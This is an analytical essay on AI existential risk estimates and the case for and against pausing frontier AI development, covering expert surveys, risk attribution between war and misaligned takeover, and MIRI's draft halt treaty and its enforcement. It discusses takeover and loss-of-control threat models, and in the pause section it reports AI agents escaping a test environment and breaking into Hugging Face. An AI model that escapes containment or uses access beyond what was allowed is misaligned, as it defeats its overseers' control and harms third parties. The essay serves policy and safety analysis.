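Risk estimates depend partly on what counts as existential. Apart from extinction, that project counted only a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. One commenter thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI takeover, because a takeover might not shrink the population or economy that much. The definition also leaves out a permanent world dictatorship with a working economy, and a slow loss of control in which people live comfortably. Someone using it would give both pathways little weight even if they thought them likely.

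AI safety specialists tend to be nearer the concerned group. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and did not ask for a breakdown, but a few respondents offered one. One expected competition between companies and countries to produce a superintelligence that nobody could control. Another thought full extinction fairly hard to cause, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology such as nuclear war.

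Almost three-quarters of the same respondents wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favoured less work on misaligned takeover. They may have thought that misalignment already had enough researchers, so these answers do not show that they considered a human takeover more likely. One critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen people with similar outlooks and had given them essays that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

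A reliable estimate of the risk from war needs the same person's answers on both the total risk of an AI catastrophe and war's share of it. Multiplying the 25% from the 2026 survey by war's 15% share from the 2020 survey gives almost 4%, but this could be misleading because the people who expect catastrophe may not be the people who worry about war. Suppose one researcher sees an 80% risk of an AI catastrophe and attributes 5% of it to war, while another sees a 4% risk and attributes half of it to war. Their risks from war are 4% and 2%, so the average is 3%. Multiplying their average total risk (42%) by their average share for war (27.5%) would give almost 12%.

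Christiano published such a breakdown in April 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of this, 22 points came from AI takeover and 9 from most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The remaining 15 came from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. The 9 points are about a fifth of his total, which is less than the survey's figure for war and misuse together, and they include disasters from which the survivors might recover. Christiano warned that his numbers were imprecise and changed from day to day.

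### Catastrophe and the failure to recover

Most newer surveys ask about global catastrophes, which are easier to define than existential ones. To use their answers, one also has to know how often a catastrophe would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the relationship in October 2026:

existential risk = (chance of catastrophe × chance of permanent loss after it) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

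The last term is for cases such as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control for good without a disaster. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a catastrophe leads to permanent loss, and a 2% chance of permanent loss without one. The existential risk is then 3% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02), and a survey about catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, and describe the formula as a way of keeping accounts, not as an estimate.

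They also warn against judging a policy only by how likely people would be to recover from a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that people survive and rebuild from 98% of the time, and a 2% chance of an AI takeover that is permanent half the time. If the two never occur together, the chance of a catastrophe is 12% and the existential risk is 1.2%, so a tenth of catastrophes are permanent. A treaty that halved the chance of war would lower the existential risk to 1.1%, but almost a sixth of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent, because the treaty would mainly prevent wars, which people usually recover from. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe would therefore fall, even though the treaty reduced both the overall risk of catastrophe and the existential risk.

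The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimates the first term. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
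|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

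If AI's 2% risk with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, so causes unrelated to AI would contribute about 5 percentage points. They also contribute about 5 points with rapid progress (15% minus 10%). This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that the experts mostly added AI's dangers to the existing ones. If they thought rapid progress would cause more nuclear wars, they presumably counted the extra wars as AI-related.

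The panel did not divide AI's share into war, takeover and other pathways, and its members disagreed about what that share should include. Those who gave AI a large share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Two forecasters who expected the same nuclear war could therefore disagree about whether to count it in AI's share.

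The institute did ask about the causes of much smaller events, in which AI leads to at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military AI. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This ranking can't be assumed to apply to existential risks, because an AI error that shuts down a power grid could easily kill 50 people but would be very unlikely to end humanity's future.

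The institute's earlier work suggests that whether AI or nuclear weapons seem the greater danger depends on the severity of the disaster being forecast. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated long-term risks. Ezra Karger, who worked on it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants forecast separately the risk of extinction and the risk that at least 10% of the world's people would die within five years. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing the smaller disaster by 2100, compared with about 2% for AI. But they gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, and nuclear weapons roughly a tenth of that.

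The superforecasters therefore expected nearly one in five AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in a hundred nuclear catastrophes. That fits RAND's finding that today's nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. So war could be the more likely catastrophe and still contribute much less to the risk of extinction. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

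The median prediction of the tournament's superforecasters for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had probably cost more than that by early 2023. Some participants complained that others had put in little effort. Many of the experts had attended events run by a movement that is especially concerned about AI, and all participants had seen a list of earlier estimates in which 5% appeared repeatedly. Both groups may have leaned towards what they already believed or had just read.

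### Competition, weapons and national security

A larger study treats competition as a risk in its own right. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, carried out with the University of Queensland, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The table shows the five they expected to be most severe, with their mean estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took new precautions:

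| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe AI. War does not appear as a separate risk, though "weapons and cyberattacks" covers part of it.

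The threshold for these percentages is far below an existential catastrophe. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage would meet it, and Hurricane Katrina caused that much damage in 2005. A race could easily cause harm on that scale without threatening humanity's future.

The categories also overlap. If a company hurrying to beat a rival releases a model that can design viruses, and terrorists use it to start an epidemic, the epidemic belongs under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Because of this overlap, the researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one figure, according to MIT Sloan. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and these alone would add up to at least 180%.

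The experts also considered a world in which governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. They still put the risk from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, but no longer put the risk from competition that high. They may consider competition easier to control than weapons. However, the study deliberately left the precautions vague, so some experts may have imagined an agreement between rivals while others imagined only better testing.

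People who work on national security are closer to the decisions that could lead to war. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, most of them current or former American officials. Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected AI to reduce it. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. Someone who expected the yearly risk to rise from 1% to 1.1% would give the same answer as someone who expected it to triple.

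Asked how AI would change conflict in general, the largest group of respondents (32%) was unsure. Another 23% expected new conflict between great powers, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change. The 42 who answered a section on nuclear weapons feared an accidental nuclear war most, for example after a false warning from an AI system.

The respondents saw a real chance of losing control of AI but considered extinction unlikely. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. But most put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. They presumably expected most losses of control to be limited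 or temporary, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and then being caught.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not ask which pathway the catastrophe would take. They recruited respondents through professional networks, which may have attracted people already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the project. The sample was entirely American. Chinese officials might weigh the dangers differently, and their beliefs would matter just as much in a crisis.

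### One hundred catastrophes

Even a perfect survey could not give war and failed coordination a single share each, because the answer depends on what one counts. Imagine 100 possible futures that end in an existential catastrophe due to AI. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

- 40 are takeovers by misaligned AI that would not have happened without a race.
- 30 are takeovers that would have happened anyway.
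- 15 are wars.
- 10 are slow losses of control.
- 5 are misuse.

Sorting them by final cause gives war 15% and misaligned takeover 70%. Someone deciding which problem to work on might prefer to ask what would have prevented each catastrophe:

| What people could have had | Catastrophes it would have prevented | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable way to align AI, used by every developer | 40 + 30 takeovers | 70% |
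| Successful coordination between rivals | 40 takeovers, 15 wars and 10 slow losses of control | 65% |

The two shares add up to 135% because either remedy would have prevented the 40 takeovers that a race made possible. Failed coordination is the final cause of only 10 of the catastrophes (the slow losses of control), or 25 counting the wars, but better coordination would have prevented 65. The percentages conflict only if someone compares shares from different counts.

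The second count is harder because separating the 40 takeovers from the 30 requires knowing whether a developer with no rivals would have found the flaw in time, which nobody can observe. If such a developer would have avoided the mistake in only 5 of the 70 cases, coordination would have prevented only 30 catastrophes. "Coordination" is also vague. An agreement never to build such AI would have prevented all 70 takeovers, and so 95 of the 100 catastrophes.

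Ord's 2020 estimates give war much more weight as a risk factor than as a final cause of catastrophe. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Nuclear war is therefore the final cause of less than 1% of the total. But Ord guessed that great-power war, as a risk factor, contributes a risk of about 1 in 60, nearly 17 times the direct risk from nuclear war. Much of the difference presumably arises because great-power hostility worsens other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and hurried AI development.

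The 2020 survey sorted catastrophes mainly by final cause, so its share of about 15% for war is comparable to the 15 wars in the example. That share doesn't show how many takeovers the respondents blamed on a race. If they blamed none on a race, war and misuse would account for nearly all the harm that better relations between people could have prevented, apart from some of the slow losses of control. If they blamed half of the takeovers on a race, rivalry would matter far more than war's share suggests.

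A new survey could measure how much weight people give to war and failed coordination by asking each respondent for the total risk, the final cause, and the chance that the same catastrophe would have happened without a race. The last answer would be the least certain, but it would show whether people who rank misalignment first also believe that rivalry causes much of it.

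## How would a pause change each pathway?

A pause would give people more time before AI becomes more capable, but different things would have to happen in that time to reduce the risk from each pathway. Researchers would have to learn how to control advanced AI, rival governments would have to become less afraid of each other, and societies would have to choose which decisions humans should keep making. "Pause" can mean anything from a company's two-week wait to a worldwide halt lasting decades, and a pause that lowers one risk may raise another.

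### Who stops, for how long, and what

Companies have already tried short pauses on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, the most advanced ones. Its competitor Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. More than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

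A government could make every developer in its country stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an American law that would impose a longer version of the company's wait on all frontier developers. Several governments could also halt development together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would halt development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favour a worldwide moratorium that could last for decades.

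Pauses also differ in whether they stop the development of AI or only its use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Nobody could use those models, but Anthropic could still train others. Armies could likewise stop using AI for certain tasks while companies kept developing it.

| Pause | Who stops | How long | What stops |
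|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | One company | At least six weeks | Training of its next model |
| Anthropic's waiting period | One company | 14 days per model | Use of a new model to build later ones |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier developers under American law | 60 to 90 days per model | Use of a new model to build later ones |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Five years | Development beyond the level of top human experts |
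| Barnett and Scher's halt | All states | Perhaps decades | Dangerous development and deployment |

### Misalignment: would researchers learn enough?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of danger. Each month that a capable model is in use gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Each step to a stronger model adds the danger that the new one has unknown properties. A halt to training delays those steps, but existing models stay in use. The halt therefore makes people safer only if they learn something that makes the later steps less dangerous.

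Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of losing control. Gan's formulas give these results for a year-long pause:

| When the pause happens | Total risk of losing control |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start | 40% |
| At the start, but researchers learn nothing during it | 76% |
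| Halfway up the scale of capability | 67% |

The late pause helps less because people spend the year with a more dangerous model. But researchers might learn more from stronger models, which would favour waiting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so a government that planned to stop at the last safe moment might miss it.

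The table shows how a pause could work, but it is not evidence that a year would be enough. The 75% and 40% come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match them. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger.

The effect of a pause depends as much on who stops as on when they stop. In the earlier example of ten developers who might each wrongly release a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so falls only from 40% to 37% if one of them stops for good. One country's pause would do more if most of the leading developers were there, but only until developers elsewhere caught up. A pause on releases alone would not prevent escapes during testing, which is how the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out.

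### War: whose fears would a pause calm?

In the earlier example of preventive war, a declining state attacks if it sees more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will soon become much stronger. A pause by both states would lower that chance, so both would have more reason to wait. They could also use the time to build defences, so a later shift in power would threaten them less.

A pause with a fixed end might only postpone the danger. If the pause ended in 2040 and Chinese leaders expected to lose the race that followed, they might consider an attack in 2039. Both states would also want to get as far as possible before a pause began, so agreeing in January to stop in December could intensify the race until then.

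If the United States stopped alone, China would have less reason to attack American data centres. American leaders would then see China catching up and might consider attacking Chinese ones, although they could restart their own programme, which would be far cheaper than a war. If China stopped alone, it would fall further behind, and falling behind makes preventive war tempting. A pause by one company would hardly affect either government unless that company was far ahead of the others in its country.

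A joint pause would also freeze the gap between the two sides. The trailing side might prefer that to falling further behind, but not if it expected to overtake the leader.

### Military AI and the slow loss of control

Pausing the training of new models would do little to prevent false alarms and rushed decisions in a crisis, because existing AI can cause them. In 2026, for example, a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. To reduce this danger, armed forces would have to stop using AI for certain tasks, such as assessing warnings of a nuclear attack.

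A state could benefit from removing AI from its missile warning and launch systems even if no other state did, since it would no longer risk launching missiles because of its own AI's mistakes. But it would also lose any help the AI gave in recognising false alarms, so removing the AI makes sense only if it causes more errors than it prevents.

A long halt to training could do more to reduce the fear of a disarming strike. It would delay AI that might locate hidden submarines, and it would give governments some of the years they need to build more submarines and mobile launchers.

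A 90-day wait would make almost no difference to a handover of decisions to AI that takes decades. The handover also depends on how widely people use AI, and that use could keep growing while training stopped. One of the AI Futures Project's options is to pause work on better models and use all the computing power to serve customers. This could speed up the handover by making existing AI cheaper and more plentiful.

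A halt of several decades could help by limiting what AI can do. If people remained better at some essential work, they would keep some of their power to strike or refuse orders. Voters would also have time to secure control over AI companies and their profits, as Norwegians did with oil. A country that restricted AI use on its own would still risk falling behind faster-growing rivals.

### MIRI's ratings of four strategies

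Barnett and Scher compare a coordinated halt with three other responses to advanced AI. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, governments leave most decisions to companies. In the threat-of-sabotage scenario, states keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They rate the risk of four bad outcomes in each:

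| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the authors' own judgements, and they favour a halt. They call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous".

MIRI's *Summary* explains many of the ratings. A national project would hurry to build systems that nobody knows how to steer, and it would give other countries a reason to attack or sabotage it. A light touch would let companies openly release powerful models, which terrorists could use to make biological weapons. The risk of war would be slightly lower than with a national project because the race might be quieter. Sabotage would slow AI development but could escalate into war.

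The low rating for war assumes that states cooperate. MIRI expects the means of stopping AI to reduce the risk of war if countries build them together. If the United States tried to force a halt on an unwilling China, the situation would be closer to the threat of sabotage, which Barnett and Scher rate high for war. The table therefore compares the strategies once they are in place and leaves out most of the danger of establishing them.

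MIRI also considers a short pause by the United States alone, to pressure other countries to join. It could work if Americans were confident that nobody else's AI was dangerous yet, but MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and politically easier to achieve.

### Could a pause backfire?

The most common objection to a pause is that a less careful rival would take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan roughly estimates how long a leader could pause before a rival caught up. Gan considers a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less and less left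 to copy. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

On these illustrative numbers, a six-week pause would use up little of the leader's lead, while a year's pause could use up all of it. A partial slowdown can also increase the danger. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the total risk worldwide if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader most when capabilities are high, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Reserving some of the leader's computing power for customers and safety research would spread the delay more evenly.

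Supporters of a long pause reply that it should include the rivals. Roussel and colleagues find that competition still dominates relations between states, but think a moratorium may be closer to serving each state's interests than people commonly assume. In the models of racing, a leader's haste protects people only if the rival would otherwise be much more reckless.

Critics also worry that hardware and ideas would pile up during a pause and then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months even if it trains nothing. After a year's pause, the developer could make what would have been 18 months of progress in about 11 months. The pause would delay the most dangerous systems by only about five months, and people would have less time to spot problems at each stage.

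The developer could avoid this by restarting more slowly. If it used an eighth of its computing power for research instead of the usual half, the remaining progress would again take 18 months. The developer would find it hard to keep to that limit if its competitors were rushing to restart. MIRI's draft treaty would limit both chips and research into better algorithms during the halt, because progress in one can make up for a limit on the other.

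A long halt might also need a world authority strong enough to become a dictatorship, and this danger could grow with time. According to the draft treaty, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year if algorithms kept improving. A project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need only about 400 after five years, so inspectors would have to check many more buildings. Restricting research would slow this trend, but it would also give the authority power over what scientists may study. The draft expresses hope that the restriction can be fairly narrow.

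Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse the power to stop AI, but think that careful design and shared control would reduce the danger. An inspectorate can do its job without governing anyone, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it checks nuclear material in many countries. MIRI considers the risk of dictatorship relatively low if states build the system for halting AI together, and higher if one state first gains a decisive advantage and then stops everyone else. Continuing AI development also risks dictatorship, since superintelligence could give a small group more power than any inspector would have.

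Other dangers would continue during a pause, including some that AI might have reduced. Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about a 5% chance of a global catastrophe unrelated to AI by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over time, it comes to about a third of a percentage point over five years. A five-year pause could add at most that much risk, even if AI would otherwise have ended those dangers immediately.

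A pause is more likely to do harm by delaying medical progress. About 60 million people die each year, and better AI might save some of them. MIRI would let people keep using narrow AI systems for biology and medicine during a moratorium, but these might achieve less than more general systems. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to object to a long halt than someone who gives great weight to future generations.

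### Would slower progress prolong the most dangerous period?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes a different case against delay. She argues that slower progress would prolong the uncertain period before AGI, which she considers the most dangerous. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

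Kreps's argument assumes that governments can observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress, and she suggests hardware audits to help them. She is therefore not recommending a secret sprint. She expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, but Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, hurrying would save little time.

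Her nuclear example also suggests that uncertainty can persist after a technology arrives. The Cuban crisis came 17 years after the first atomic bomb and 13 years after the Soviet Union tested its own. Governments would probably remain unsure about each other's AI after AGI too, especially if the AI kept improving.

A pause could be as dangerous as Kreps fears if each side suspected the other of secretly continuing. If inspectors could confirm that both had stopped at a known level, the pause would last longer but involve less guesswork. Her argument therefore supports openness more than speed.

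### How much extra risk of war would be worth it?

Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and war has a 2% chance. Ignoring any overlap, the total is 12%. If a pause cuts the misalignment risk to 6%, it lowers the total only if the risk from war stays below 6%, three times its original level.

The acceptable increase shrinks quickly if the pause works less well:

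| What the pause achieves | Misalignment risk | Break-even risk from war |
|---|---|---|
| It works as hoped | 6% | 6% |
| It achieves half as much | 8% | 4% |
| It works half the time, and otherwise collapses into a rush with an 11% risk | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Researchers learn nothing useful | 10% | 2% |

A pause could also make war less likely. If it cut the risk from war to 1% and reduced the risk from misalignment as hoped, the total risk would fall from 12% to 7%.

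These figures count only existential catastrophes, so they can favor a pause even if it makes a world war certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war over AI, and one such war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from war is then 0.2%. If a pause made the war certain, that risk would rise to 2%. This is an increase of 1.8 percentage points, less than the four points by which the pause reduces the risk from misalignment. But the war could kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe. A government considering a pause should therefore count global catastrophes as well, and it would then tolerate a much smaller increase in the chance of war.

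### What people were proposing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This resembles the first half of MIRI's plan, in which states build the means to stop AI before deciding whether to use them.

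According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence.

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block dangerous training or releases. The wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster and faster. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Those controls could protect the American lead during a slowdown by slowing China's progress, but they could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States aims to hold their country back.

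The wait would be much milder than a halt, since developers could still train new models with help from their older ones. The wait could still matter because AI's help appears to speed up development considerably. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with that help.

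According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit on the same day. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies could afford the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Exempting small models would reduce that burden, but safety advocates warn that people can download these models and remove their safeguards.

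Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down by themselves. He would rather discipline them through product liability, under which people harmed by AI could sue, than require official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that it would survive and have to pay for, but it deters less strongly against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

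Anthropic's behaviour suggests that voluntary restraint has limits. It adopted a 14-day wait, although its chief executive thinks the law should require at least 60 days. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, with investors adding to the pressure. He thinks many people in the industry see an indefinite pause as impractical because they expect someone to build the technology eventually. They hope a modest slowdown will leave enough time for safeguards.

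In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no rules are necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law by early December. Even if Congress adopted Amodei's plan, the law would not bind Chinese developers, so its effect on the risk of war would depend partly on how China responded.

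## Could a pause be agreed and enforced without causing a war?

A joint pause would reassure the United States and China only if each believed the other had stopped. Each would therefore need a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. Each would also need a way to respond to cheating, and the strongest responses are acts of war.

### What would inspectors look for?

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed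 to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new AI chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

Once inspectors find the chips, they must also check how they are used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model exchange far more data than chips that are running one, so inspectors could make training impractical by allowing only slow connections between chips. They could also measure a data centre's power use, or rerun some of its work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. Monitoring devices built into the chips might eventually replace inspectors on site, but the draft estimates that good ones would take two to five years to develop.

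Better algorithms are much harder to detect. By one estimate cited in the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold. A few people with ordinary computers might find the next such improvement. To catch them, governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, so governments could keep track of many of them, but millions of people know the basics of AI.

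Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban because they were hard to detect. Algorithmic research is also hard to detect, but an AI pause could not leave it out as easily, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs.

### What MIRI's draft would require

The draft that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Countries would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would also ban any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limits are set low to leave a margin for progress in algorithms.

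Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each country would update its list of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

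MIRI's draft calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scaling this up shows how fast a larger hidden group could break the limit:

| Number of H100s | How easy to find, according to the draft | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months |

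Intelligence agencies might miss a group of 1,000 H100 chips, which could break the pause's limit on training compute in under two weeks. But breaking the limit is a long way from building superintelligence. The same chips would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger than the limit, which is closer to the size of the largest runs in 2025. That delay would give other countries time to find the chips, provided algorithms did not improve much in the meantime.

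An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and try to bring in every other country. MIRI's researchers think developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries stopped.

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council can order one only by consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's council vote to stop it.

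The draft relies on national intelligence agencies to fill this gap. The United States and China would each run their own checks, receive all the data that the agreement's technical staff collected, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures could reveal cheating, but a superpower accused after refusing an inspection would still have no neutral forum in which to prove its innocence.

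### From a complaint to an air strike

Enforcement would begin with a written complaint, which the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. If the council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force.

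A war could start at this last stage, especially if the target were a nuclear power that feared losing its weapons. The earlier stages carry less risk, though a country that expected an attack might strike first once a complaint became public.

The draft limits the use of force to prevent escalation. An attack must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping dangerous AI development. The attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not seize territory or change the other country's government. The council would review the attack afterwards. In return, every member would promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression or to retaliate. Its drafters spell out these terms in advance because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter cheating and less open to abuse. They also expect leaders who understand the danger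 of superintelligence to accept limited military action against a rogue project.

These rules might help a government that wanted to avoid a wider war. But the promise not to retaliate matters most when a country has a secret project, and such a country has already broken the agreement, so it is the least likely to keep that promise. Countries that never joined have made no such promise, yet the draft would allow attacks on them too. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, the council could not rule on whether the attack was justified unless both countries agreed.

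The danger also depends on the target. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and no great power entered the war on Iran's side. If the United States and China acted together against a small country's AI project, they could probably avoid a great-power war too. But the strikes did not settle the conflict with Iran, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again.

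False alarms would make enforcement more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a rival has a secret project. Intelligence agencies would detect 90% of such projects, but they would also report one 5% of the time when there was none. A report would then be right only about 15% of the time. If an independent, equally accurate inspection also found signs of a project, the probability that one existed would rise to about 77%. A government that attacked without waiting for the inspection would usually be attacking a country with no secret project.

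### A success and a failure

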